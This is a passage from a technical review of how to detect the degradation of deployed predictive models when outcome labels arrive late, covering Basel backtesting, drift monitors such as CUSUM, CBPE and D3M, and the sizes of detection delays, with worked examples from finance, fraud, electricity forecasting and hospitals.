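| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone in about one of every nine yearly tests, but a model that produces breaches at twice the intended rate still stays green 44% of the time. The committee uses three zones because, with only 250 days of data, no single cut-off keeps the risks of rejecting an accurate model and accepting a bad one both low. It treats a red result as almost certain evidence of a bad model and an amber one as a reason to ask questions.

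The current version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, effective from January 2023, still has these boundaries, though countries put the standard into law on their own timetables. The multiplier used in the bank's capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and is 2.00 in the red. The step from 1.50 to 1.70 has a statistical basis, because five breaches in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution the 99% loss limit is about 1.13 times the 98% limit.

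The bank must count breaches twice, once using its actual profits and losses and once using those it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. The higher count applies. A day without usable data also counts as a breach, so missing records can't lower the count.

Individual trading desks face a separate, lenient test. A desk may no longer use its own model to calculate capital requirements if it has more than 12 breaches at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in 12 months. By the committee's probabilities, a desk whose model has four times the intended number of 99% breaches would stay within the 99% limit about 80% of the time.

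### How the methods compare

The table assumes that labels have matured and that the operator has set each method up sensibly.

| Method | Main assumptions | False alarms | Sudden decline | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Known normal level and spread | Depend on the alarm line | Fast with a short half-life | Good against a fixed baseline |
| CUSUM | As above, with independent scores | Average time between them | Best near the chosen shift size | Good |
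| DDM | Independent right-or-wrong scores | No lifetime limit | Slower after a long good record | Weak |
| ADWIN | Independent scores within fixed bounds | Limit per window only | Good | Slower, as the decline affects both parts of the window |
| Forecast breakdown | Sound estimate of the standard error | Fixed rate for one test | Diluted by good results in the test period | Detects the average decline |
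| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Independent losses within fixed bounds | Lifetime limit | Diluted by good results since deployment | Slow |
| Timans and colleagues | Losses within fixed bounds | Lifetime limit | Good with adaptive stakes | Good once the loss passes the limit |
| Basel traffic light | Independent days | 10.8% amber, 0.03% red per test | Visible if breaches bunch together | Slow, with a 250-day count |

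For a model with frequent labels and a known normal error rate, CUSUM is a sensible default. An always-valid test is better if each alarm is expensive and the operator must be able to justify it. Both methods depend on how closely the scores resemble independent draws.

### When outcomes overlap

Because Sanderink's 20-day returns overlap, one market shock can produce a month of bad scores. A monitor that treats them as separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. If the correlation between scores fades at a constant rate from ρ for neighbouring days, the variance of the weighted average grows by the factor

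(1 + (1 − λ)ρ) / (1 − (1 − λ)ρ)

For Sanderink's ranker, ρ is about 0.87, so with a half-life of 30 days the factor is about 12 and the standard deviation is 3.5 times the naive value. If the paper's "IC stability" is the mean divided by the standard deviation, as usual, then daily rank correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.185 before 2024. This gives the weighted average a naive standard deviation of 0.020, so the 2024 collapse from 0.072 to 0.010 would be a fall of about three standard deviations. With the corrected standard deviation of 0.070, the same fall is less than one standard deviation. A three-sigma alarm based on the naive figure would give many false alarms while the ranker was working normally.

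Clustering also makes the Basel probabilities unreliable. Suppose a model's breaches come in groups of five, with one group every two years on average. The model still averages 2.5 breaches a year, but the chance of at least five in a year rises from 10.8% to about 39%, and the chance of ten or more from 0.03% to about 9%. Breaches did cluster in March 2020. A supervisor may still want to know about clusters, because a good risk model should raise its estimate after the first shock. But the supervisor can't tell from the count alone whether a model adapts too slowly or is too optimistic every day.

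Always-valid tests have the same weakness. Timans and colleagues allow dependent losses but require the expected loss, given everything seen so far, to stay below the limit. With overlapping returns, a bad score yesterday makes a bad score today likely, so the condition fails during any unlucky month, even if the model's long-run average loss is below the limit.

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) monitored the errors of an adaptive filter that corrects forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar series. Each forecast covers 96 time steps and the next starts one step later, so neighbouring labels share 95 of their 96 values. The monitor's guarantee assumes that the order of the scores carries no information. On artificial scores that met this assumption, the monitor gave an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real series, it gave at least one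 alarm in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed alarms in only about seven.

Some of those alarms may have been correct, since real series do change. Han and Qu therefore also ran the complete system on artificial data with a fixed pattern and random noise, so there were no changes to detect. All 60 runs gave false alarms, most likely because the filter's constant adjustments make its errors depend on one another, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

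For a 20-day forecast, an operator can restore independence by keeping only every twentieth score, but that leaves about 12 a year. The operator can instead keep all the scores and set the threshold by simulation, which wastes less data. This involves resampling a period in which the model worked, in blocks long enough to preserve the overlap, and raising the threshold until the monitor gives no more false alarms than the operator can tolerate. Han and Qu recommend a similar check for any always-valid monitor, in which the operator runs the finished system on data without a failure, for as long as it will be in use, and counts the alarms.

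## How late does a realised-performance signal arrive?

A higher alarm threshold prevents false alarms but also makes the monitor slower. The time between a model's failure and the alarm has four parts: maturation, reporting, accumulation and smoothing.

Suppose the parcel shop's error rate jumps from 8% to 12%. Parcels take three days to arrive, so the first outcomes under the new conditions occur three days later (maturation). The carrier sends its delivery records the next morning, which adds a day (reporting).

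The shop then needs enough records to tell a real rise from chance (accumulation). With n parcels, the measured error rate has a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / n). A rise of four percentage points equals two standard errors when n is about 184, roughly one day's parcels. But the shop watches a plain 30-day average and raises the alarm at 10%. If the error rate jumps from 8% to 12%, that average needs 15 days of new results to reach 10%, about 14 days more than it takes to collect 184 records (smoothing).

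The total delay is 19 days, and instant labels would remove only four of them. The other 15 remain because one wrong prediction is not enough to show that the model has stopped working, and because the average still includes earlier correct predictions.

The time needed to accumulate enough cases depends heavily on the size of the change. If the change is a quarter as large, the shop needs 16 times as many cases, so detecting a rise from 8% to 9% would take about 2,900 parcels, or 16 days' worth. The delay from smoothing is partly a choice, since the shop could average over a shorter period and accept more false alarms.

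### An 85-day delay

Suppose a stock ranker's average daily rank correlation drops overnight from 0.07 to −0.02. Labels take 20 trading days and the operator's weighted average has a half-life of 30 days, as for Sanderink's ranker. Once n of the new scores have matured, the expected value of the average is

−0.02 + 0.09 × 2^(−n/30)

This reaches zero when n = 30 × log₂(4.5) ≈ 65. The first label takes 20 days to arrive, so the average crosses zero about 85 trading days, or four months, after the break. With instant labels, it would still take about 65 trading days.

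If the market changes on a single day, the signal comes slightly sooner. The return periods of forecasts made in the preceding 20 days extend past the change, so those forecasts score worse too. If their scores worsen in proportion to the share of the return period that falls after the change, the average crosses zero after about 75 trading days.

The table shows how the half-life affects the delay and false alarms. It assumes normally distributed scores with a daily standard deviation of 0.185 and a correlation of 0.87 between successive days, the values for Sanderink's ranker. The last column gives the share of days on which the average would be below zero while the model is working normally, with a mean score of 0.07.

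| Half-life (trading days) | New scores until the average crosses zero | Trading days after the break | Normal days below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (newest score only) | 1 | 21 | 35% |
| 10 | 22 | 42 | 26% |
| 30 | 65 | 85 | 16% |
| 60 | 130 | 150 | 9% |
| 120 | 260 | 280 | 3% |

With a half-life of 30 days, an alarm at zero would be on for about one normal day in six. Reducing that to 3% of normal days takes a half-life of 120 days, but the average then crosses zero more than a year after the break. Raising the alarm line to 0.04 involves a similar trade-off. At a 30-day half-life, the average falls to that level after about 38 trading days, but it would also be below it on a third of normal days. These crossing times describe the expected path, and with so much noise an actual average could cross much earlier or later.

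Short-term outcomes don't remove the wait entirely. In the spring of 2026, Sanderink's monitoring system ran weekly tests and issued an alert if the gate's score stayed below 0.30 for two weeks. On 6 April, four days after the tariff announcement, the score was still 0.330, although the ranker did very badly that week. The score fell to 0.247 on 13 April, once the bad result had entered the average. The alert came on 20 April, 18 days after the announcement. The score never fell below 0.20, the level at which the gate in the main study suspends the model.

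### Why the stock ranker would need 722 days

An average can cross a line long before the evidence is convincing. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink estimates how many trading days of results it would take to distinguish a real drop in the ranker's skill from chance:

D = (z² · s² / Δ²) · (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

Here z is the required number of standard errors, s² the variance of the daily rank correlation, Δ the drop to detect, and φ the correlation between one day's value and the next. Sanderink uses z = 2, s² = 0.0116, Δ = 0.028 and φ = 0.847. With the unrounded inputs, detecting the drop takes about 722 trading days, nearly three years, against a budget of 30.

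The ranker covers few stocks, so each day's result is noisy. Even if a model's skill never changes, the rank correlation across N unrelated stocks has a variance of roughly 1/N, or about 0.0116 for the median of 86 stocks. Autocorrelation, largely from the overlapping returns, then multiplies the delay by about 12.

| Stocks | Correlation between successive days | Detection delay (trading days) |
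|---|---|---|
| 86 | 0.847 | 722 |
| 86 | 0.5 | 179 |
| 86 | 0 | 60 |
| 150 | 0.847 | 414 |
| 500 | 0.847 | 124 |
| 800 | 0.847 | 78 |

At the measured autocorrelation, the ranker would need about 2,070 stocks to meet the 30-day budget. With 86 stocks, the smallest drop in rank correlation detectable in 30 days is about 0.137. That is nearly twice the ranker's average before 2024, so its skill would have to reverse almost completely to produce a drop that large.

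The operator can't reach the 60-day figure by keeping only every twentieth score, because collecting 60 such scores would take 1,200 trading days.

The 722-day delay is also for a fairly small drop, the 0.028 in the formula. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so the 0.062 fall in the ranker's average in 2024 would take about 147 trading days to detect, and the 0.09 drop in the earlier example about 70. Waiting for the first label adds another 20 days to each.

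However, the formula probably understates the noise. Its variance of 0.0116 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.108, but the standard deviation of the ranker's daily results before 2024 was about 0.185. Using that value nearly triples every delay. Establishing the 2024 collapse would then take more than 400 trading days, and the whole holdout had only 284. By this standard, the failure that motivated the gate isn't clearly distinguishable from a long run of bad luck at the 20-day horizon.

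The result is closer to a typical detection delay than to the minimum Sanderink calls it. After D days, the expected drop equals two standard errors, so a test with that threshold would still miss about half of such drops. A test could also detect one sooner by chance.

Sanderink also combined four signals halfway through the holding period, which gave a delay of about 100 trading days, and presents this as a sevenfold improvement. The improvement may not be real, because the calculation leaves out the autocorrelation factor, and without that factor the rank correlation alone needs only 60 days.

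### The same decline with four label delays

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, varied the label delay while keeping the decline the same. They used a survey on mental health in the technology industry and a model that predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. They then built a simulator that generates artificial respondents. In 20 equal steps, they halved the effect of work interference on seeking treatment, so that people whose mental health interfered with their work became less likely to seek it.

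Each step uses 500 new respondents to measure the model's precision, the share of its "yes" predictions that are correct. At an assumed 300 respondents a day, a step lasts about 1.7 days. The detector gives an alarm when precision is more than five percentage points below its starting value of 78.3%.

| Label delay | First alarm within the 20 steps | First alarm if the run had continued |
|---|---|---|
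| None | Step 6, about day 10 | |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 | |
| One month | None | Step 24, about day 40 |
| One year | None | Step 225, about day 375 |

The last column adds each label delay to the six steps the detector needed with instant labels. It shows that the two slow detectors raised no alarm because the simulation, which covered only about 33 days, ended before they received the labels that would have triggered one.

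Even with instant labels, the detector gave no alarm for the first five steps of the decline. With a sample of 500 respondents, precision has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a small drop is hard to detect. The alarm at step 6 was probably partly luck, because precision then recovered and the detector gave no alarm for the next three steps. From step 10, around day 17, it gave an alarm at every step.

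Lafrance and colleagues also ran three kinds of monitor that use no labels:

- A measure of how far each of the 22 inputs had moved from its original distribution gave an alarm in 14 of 21 samples. The first came at step 2, when precision was still 77.7%.
- A statistical test on the model's three most important inputs never gave an alarm.
- A monitor that checks whether the inputs still fit their usual joint pattern never gave one either.

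The simulated change does not alter the inputs, so no input monitor could have detected it and all 14 alarms were false. The result still shows that an operator waiting for labels might have one monitor that raises alarms most of the time and two that never do.

### How long labels take in practice

In card fraud, nearly all of the delay comes from reporting, because the fraud is complete when the payment goes through. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) attributes the delay to the time cardholders need to notice the misuse and file a dispute. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), their requests to reverse a payment (chargebacks) come nearly a month after the transaction, and some cardholders never notice the fraud. If the model also failed to flag it, a monitor would count that prediction as correct.

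The lag depends on which event the operator accepts as the label, and a blocked card is a faster label. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long blocking took in a real detection system. The bank had blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

Advertisers predict whether a person who sees an advertisement will convert, meaning buy something or take another desired action. For two advertisers in *MTL-MHOL* (2026), 34% and 52% of conversions came within five minutes of the first view, and the slowest took 22 and 18 hours. In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, most conversions came within a day, but some took up to 12 days. *Display advertising* (2017) gives a range from a few milliseconds to months after the click.

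These figures describe only the people who converted. Someone who hasn't bought after an hour may still buy tomorrow, so the advertiser can't record a "no" until the waiting period ends. Confirming a model's false positives therefore takes the full waiting period, even if most sales happen within minutes.

Loans have the same asymmetry. A borrower can default within months, but the lender can't be sure a two-year loan will be repaid in full until the two years are over, unless the borrower repays early. In cancer screening, a biopsy can settle a suspected case fairly soon, whereas a missed cancer is discovered only through symptoms or a later test. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that clinical labels may lag by months or years, and that confirming a suspected problem in the fields it covers can take six months or longer.

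At the other extreme, labels for electricity demand arrive quickly because the grid operator measures demand continuously. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) used half-hourly figures and gave its models the previous day's demand as an input, so labels were available within about a day.

| Prediction | Typical wait for the label | Main cause | Source |
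|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | About a day | Maturation | Obst and colleagues |
| Advertising conversion | Mostly under a day, up to 12 days | Maturation | *MTL-MHOL* |
| Card fraud, from blocked cards | Mostly within 7–10 days | Reporting | *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* |
| Card fraud, from chargebacks | Nearly a month | Reporting | *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* |
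| Default on a two-year loan | Up to two years | Maturation | Length of the loan |
| Clinical outcomes | Months or years | Both | *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* |

### Electricity forecasts in the 2020 lockdown

The French lockdown of March 2020 caused models of electricity demand to fail suddenly, in a setting where labels arrive almost at once. The leading forecasting tool at EDF, the main French electricity provider, is a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. Obst and colleagues, who worked for EDF, fitted one such model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

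When businesses closed and people stayed at home, demand fell and began to resemble Saturday demand every day. The model had no input for a lockdown, so it kept predicting too much demand. It received the previous day's lower demand, but it had learned day-to-day changes, such as the usual rise from Sunday to Monday, that no longer held. In the first few weeks, experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

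Obst and colleagues compared several ways of adapting the model. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Slow Kalman filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Slow Kalman filter, reset at the lockdown | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Faster Kalman filter, reset at the lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
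| Standard model, fine-tuned on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted mix of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

A Kalman filter corrects the model's coefficients after each new observation, in proportion to the latest forecast error. The correction is larger when the estimated uncertainty in the coefficients is higher. After years of stable data, that uncertainty was tiny, so the slow filter barely changed the coefficients, and its first-month error was almost the same as the standard model's. Resetting the uncertainty to a high value on 16 March gave new data much more weight, and the error fell to 2.79%.

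Both versions of the slow filter received the same labels at the same time, so the gap of two percentage points between them is due entirely to smoothing delay, caused by the weight of old data. Obst and colleagues took the reset date from the lockdown, not from the model's errors, so knowing about outside events helped them judge when past results had stopped being relevant.

Even the best single adaptation method still had about twice the usual error in the first month and came close to normal only in the second period.

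The weighted mix did better, but partly because it included a forecast chosen with hindsight. The mix gives more weight to forecasts that have recently done well, and one of its 12 forecasts treats every day as a Saturday. Obst and colleagues added that forecast after seeing that lockdown demand looked like Saturday demand. It was poor on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but it improved the mix because it predicted too little while the others predicted too much. Without it, the mix had an error of 3.01%, worse than the best single method.

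They also used labels from Italy, where the lockdown had begun a week earlier. Applying the Italian changes to the French model reduced its root-mean-square error over the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts, when there was little French lockdown data to learn from. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and in the second period this version's error was 6.09%, about twice the standard model's.

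Getting labels quickly doesn't guarantee that updating a model will fix it. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that updating several forecasting models with new observations made almost no difference during lockdowns. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had an error of 8.20% both before and after the update.

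Labels arrive later for forecasts made further ahead. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) examined such forecasts for France and Germany. Demand dropped sharply in spring 2020 but rebounded quickly once restrictions ended, so a model that had adapted to the low level could keep predicting low demand for months after the rebound. Adding the lockdown dates to the model in retrospect did not fully solve the problem.

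## Can the delay be shortened?

A better alarm rule can shorten the delay caused by smoothing, but it can't produce a label before the outcome exists. To find out sooner whether a model works, an operator can score it on the part of the outcome that has already happened, estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs, track other measures that tend to change with its errors, or pay someone to determine the correct label early.

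### Scoring the first five days

After five trading days, a quarter of a 20-day holding period is over. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink uses these partial returns to build a faster monitor for the stock ranker:

partial RankIC(t) = rank correlation between the scores on day t and the returns from day t to day t + 5

This value is available 15 trading days before the full one. Sanderink smooths the series with a half-life of 10 trading days, then applies a CUSUM with a threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of about 10% in the years up to 2023.

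The method assumes that the first five days are representative of all 20. Suppose the ranker's skill is spread evenly over the holding period and daily returns are independent. A five-day return then has a quarter of the expected gain of a 20-day return but half its standard deviation, so the expected rank correlation is half as large. The 2024 fall from 0.072 to 0.010 would become one from 0.036 to 0.005. Detecting a drop half the size takes four times as many independent results, but each 20-day period contains four five-day periods, so the two effects cancel. Partial outcomes therefore give the first result sooner but don't provide more evidence per month.

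Sanderink tested the monitor on the ranker's "breaks", the periods of poor results described earlier. A break starts when the five-day average of the daily rank correlation falls below the 30th percentile of its values in the development period and stays there for at least three days. Of the 33 breaks before 2024, 21 had no input drift beforehand.

| | Partial-outcome monitor | Slow realised average |
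|---|---|---|
| AUROC for breaks | 0.796 | 0.714 |
| Breaks caught, out of the 21 without prior input drift | 10 | 5 |

When both monitors caught a break, the partial-outcome monitor caught it a median of 25 trading days earlier. On breaks preceded by input drift, the two monitors had practically the same AUROC.

The partial-outcome monitor's 0.796 can't be compared directly with the combined index's score of about 0.72, because the two were scored on different targets. The index was scored on whether the newest matured rank correlation was above zero, while the monitor was scored on whether a break was under way. The slow average scored 0.714 on the monitor's target, so the monitor improves on it by about 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.13.

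The count of breaks is weaker evidence. The faster monitor missed 11 of the 21 breaks, and the slow average caught only five, so the median lead comes from at most five breaks. Even if the faster monitor caught those same five and five more, an exact test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.06. Many of the breaks were probably brief bad spells, because the 30th percentile is not a very strict threshold.

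A lead of 25 days is also longer than the 15 days that partial returns can save. The rest presumably comes from the shorter half-life and the CUSUM, both of which an operator could apply to full 20-day outcomes. Sanderink changed all three at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much partial outcomes contribute.

Partial outcomes mislead when a model's early and late results differ. From March to July 2024, the ranker's average rank correlation was −0.013 at 20 days, but 0.070 at 60 days and 0.142 at 90 days. A fund that held stocks for 90 days but judged the model on the first 20 would have stopped using it even though it was working.

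Lenders face the same problem when they extrapolate from early defaults. Suppose a quarter of all defaults on two-year loans usually occur in the first six months. A lender that sees 50 defaults in that period expects 200 in total. If it lets new borrowers skip payments during the first six months, some defaults will happen later. It might then see only 30 early defaults and expect 120 in total, although 200 borrowers will still default.

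### Adding a fast input signal to a slow realised one

Sanderink also tried to shorten the delay by combining the realised average with a same-day measure of input drift. This seemed somewhat promising because the drift measure predicted whether the realised average would be unusually low ten trading days later, with an AUROC of 0.637.

The combinations included alarms triggered when either signal crossed its threshold, weighted averages of the two signals, and rules with separate thresholds for starting and ending an alarm. With false alarms held at 10%, the median gain in warning time was 0 trading days. The weighted averages had nearly the same AUROC as the slow signal alone. Triggering an alarm on either signal raised the false-alarm rate to 18%, close to the 19% expected from two independent signals that each give false alarms 10% of the time.

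Sanderink then split the breaks by whether input drift had preceded them. At the 90-day horizon, the drift measure did about as well as the slow signal on breaks with prior drift. On breaks without it, the drift measure's AUROC was 0.26 lower. This fits the principle that input monitors can't detect a pure concept shift, but the comparison is partly circular because Sanderink sorted the breaks using the same measure being tested. A measure will naturally do badly on breaks chosen because it was low beforehand.

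Sanderink acknowledges the problem. It also affects a comparison that favours partial outcomes, which scored 0.760 on the breaks without prior drift, against 0.393 for the drift measure. It doesn't affect the median gain of zero, which doesn't depend on how the breaks were sorted. Nor does it explain why one monitor caught ten breaks and the other five, because neither monitor was used to decide which breaks had prior drift.

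### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) needs no outcomes from the current period. It uses the probabilities that a model attaches to its predictions, and the open-source library NannyML includes it. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the calculation for a model with two classes. If p is the predicted probability of a "yes" and the model answers "yes" when p is at least t, the expected counts are:

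- true positives: the sum of p over all cases with p ≥ t
- false positives: the sum of 1 − p over the same cases
- false negatives: the sum of p over all cases with p < t
- true negatives: the sum of 1 − p over the same cases

These four numbers give an estimate of accuracy or any other metric based on such counts.

The method assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of cases with a predicted probability of 80% turn out to be "yes". A calibrated model isn't necessarily accurate. *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024) gives the example of a model that ignores its inputs and assigns every class the same probability. If the classes are equally common, this model is perfectly calibrated. With two classes, CBPE would correctly estimate its accuracy as 50%.

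Neural networks are typically overconfident, so their raw probabilities would make CBPE too optimistic. An operator can correct these probabilities using older labelled cases. The method in *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) sorts predictions into equal-width bins by confidence and uses known outcomes to measure how often the model is right in each bin. More complex methods did no better in the paper's experiments.

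The earlier bank example shows what happens when calibration is lost. The model predicts that 1,000 applicants will repay, with a probability of 95% for each of the 800 salaried applicants and 80% for each of the 200 self-employed ones. CBPE therefore estimates 800 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.20 = 80 errors, or 8%.

| | CBPE estimate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 8% | 8% |
| Self-employed share rises to 30% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
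| Self-employed default rate rises to 45% | 8% | 13% |

In the second row, CBPE detects the increase up to two years before the loans end. In the third row, the applications look the same, so the model still gives self-employed applicants an 80% chance of repaying when the true figure is 55%. CBPE's estimate stays at 8% and misses the failure. The bank could discover that the model is no longer calibrated by comparing its probabilities with outcomes, but it is still waiting for those outcomes.

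Average thresholded confidence (ATC) depends less on the exact probabilities. The operator uses labelled test cases to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 92% of test cases, the threshold is set so that 92% of them score above it. The operator then applies the same threshold to new cases. If 85% score above it, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

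In Sanderink's experiment with altered pictures, ATC's estimates were wrong by 6.1 percentage points on average. Averaging the network's confidence gave an error of 22.6 points, because the network was overconfident. ATC assumes that the link between confidence and correctness stays the same, so, like CBPE, it fails in the bank's third row. It also did not help with the stock ranker, where a version adapted to stocks identified bad days with an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

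### Measuring disagreement between models

If several models fit the old data equally well but give different answers to new cases, the old data did not settle those answers and the deployed model may be wrong about them. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, turn this idea into a monitor called D3M. It works in five steps:

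1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the class scores for each case, instead of a single set of scores. The average over this distribution gives the model's normal prediction, ȳ.
2. Draw a random batch of m cases from held-out data of the usual kind, without their labels.
3. Sample K alternative sets of predictions for the batch. For each set k, calculate the share of cases on which it differs from the normal predictions: d_k = (1/m) · Σ 1[ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i], where 1[…] is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree.
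4. Record the largest of these shares, φ. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on many batches to find the normal range of φ.
5. After deployment, calculate φ for each batch of m new cases. Give an alarm if it reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the normal values.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues used 5,000 alternative sets and 1,000 normal batches. With α = 0.05, only about 50 of the 1,000 normal batches reached the alarm level. Taking the largest disagreement makes the monitor sensitive to any plausible alternative that disagrees with the deployed model. After deployment, the monitor needs neither labels nor the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on every device.

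The clinical test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using about 900 features such as laboratory results and diagnoses. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained it on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M gave few false alarms compared with the other methods.

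To create a harmful shift, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing shares of patients over 85 to the test data. About 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older group. The model did clearly worse as the share of older patients grew. D3M detected this, but so did all the other methods.

The false-alarm result is the more useful of the two because unnecessary warnings are a common complaint about monitoring. However, the hospitals' records contained no natural failure, and the failure D3M found came from an extreme change of patients, which a simple check of their ages would also have revealed.

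D3M's speed depends on how many cases the operator collects before each check. The table shows how often D3M detected three known harmful shifts: heart patients from other hospitals, new photographs collected to resemble an old test set, and tissue images from another hospital.

| Cases per batch | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
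| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

A hospital that admits 200 patients in two days could therefore detect such a shift well before the 14-day outcomes arrive. With batches of up to 50 cases, an older disagreement method, Detectron, did better in six of nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

These detection rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues repeated the procedure until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on normal data, and counted only those. An operator could apply the same filter, because it needs only normal data, but they don't report how many runs failed it. They also chose settings that gave high detection rates on the harmful shifts, which an operator couldn't do without examples of the future failure.

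The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule connecting inputs and outcomes doesn't change. If the same kinds of patient arrive but a new treatment alters their chances of survival, the models disagree no more than before. D3M can also fail under an input shift if the deployed model was poorly trained. The alternatives may then disagree with it as much on old cases as on new ones, and the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate however many cases the operator collects.

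### Proxies while labels are pending

Operators who wait months for outcomes often combine several indirect measures. Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* lists seven kinds: shifts in the model's scores, shifts in its inputs, its uncertainty, disagreement between models, operational signs such as complaints or manual overrides, labels that mature early, and approximate labels from other sources.

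Solozobov tested the first three proxies on 590,540 online card payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The payments covered 182 days, divided into six periods of about a month. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first period and used the other five for testing. The proxies were combined with the age and number of available labels into a score from 0 to 1. Solozobov then created three artificial changes that grew stronger over time. A change counted as detected if it lowered the score by more than 0.05 compared with the same period without the change.

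The last column of the table shows the model's F1 score, calculated with the labels. F1 combines the share of fraud alerts that are correct with the share of frauds caught. A perfect score is 1.

| Artificial change | Periods in which the proxies detected it | F1, first to last test period |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.178 to 0.142 |
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.179 to 0.123 |
| Noise added and labels flipped | 5 of 5 | 0.171 to 0.041 |
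| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.162 to 0.008 |

The zero follows from the design, as it did with the relabelled pictures. In the last period the combined score was 0.294, the same as it would have been without the change. It would have been 0.008 if calculated with the true labels.

The two perfect results are less impressive than they look. In the first test period, the added noise left F1 practically unchanged, at 0.179 compared with 0.178, yet the study counts this as a successful detection, which an operator might call a false alarm. The test also compares each period with an identical one that has no artificial change, and no operator has such a comparison. Even without the artificial change, the score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 as labels became older and scarcer, so an operator would have to separate the effect of drift from this decline.

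Solozobov did not test the proxies most likely to detect a concept shift, such as complaints and early labels, which contain partial information about outcomes. If borrowers start asking to postpone payments, a lender has evidence of trouble long before the loans end, even if the application forms look normal.

Such a proxy works only while its relation to the outcome stays the same. If the lender adds a "postpone payment" button to its app, requests may double without any rise in defaults. Complaint numbers can also change because of staffing, policy or the season. The lender therefore has to keep checking the proxy against real outcomes. Solozobov recommends doing this regularly because no set of label-free proxies can rule out a concept shift.

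### Paying for labels

In some applications the correct label can already be determined, and the operator can pay to obtain it. A bank can phone cardholders about recent payments instead of waiting for complaints, and a hospital can ask specialists to read a sample of scans that a model has already classified. This removes most of the wait for labels, but the operator still needs enough of them to distinguish a real change in performance from chance variation.

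Suppose a model normally misreads a share p₀ of scans and the hospital wants to detect a rise to p₁. The number of random scans it needs is approximately

n = [z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. If the normal error rate is 8%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Error rate to detect | Scans to review | Working days at 20 scans a day |
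|---|---|---|
| 16% | About 90 | 5 |
| 12% | About 325 | 17 |
| 10% | About 1,220 | 61 |

If the true outcomes take six months to arrive, even the slowest of these audits saves time. But the calculation is for a single audit, so a hospital that tests its results after every batch needs one of the always-valid tests described earlier, or it will get too many false alarms.

An audit needs a much larger sample when the outcome is rare. A bank needs up to 96 confirmed frauds to estimate, within about ten percentage points, the share of frauds that a model catches. If 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, it would have to check about 2,700 randomly chosen payments to find that many.

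The bank could save work by checking only the payments the model flags, but it would then learn nothing about the frauds the model misses. It would do better to sample every group at random, take more cases from the difficult groups, and weight the results by each group's true share. The saving can be modest, though. If 80% of scans have a 5% error rate and 20% have a 20% error rate, the best allocation needs only about 12% fewer labels than a simple random sample.

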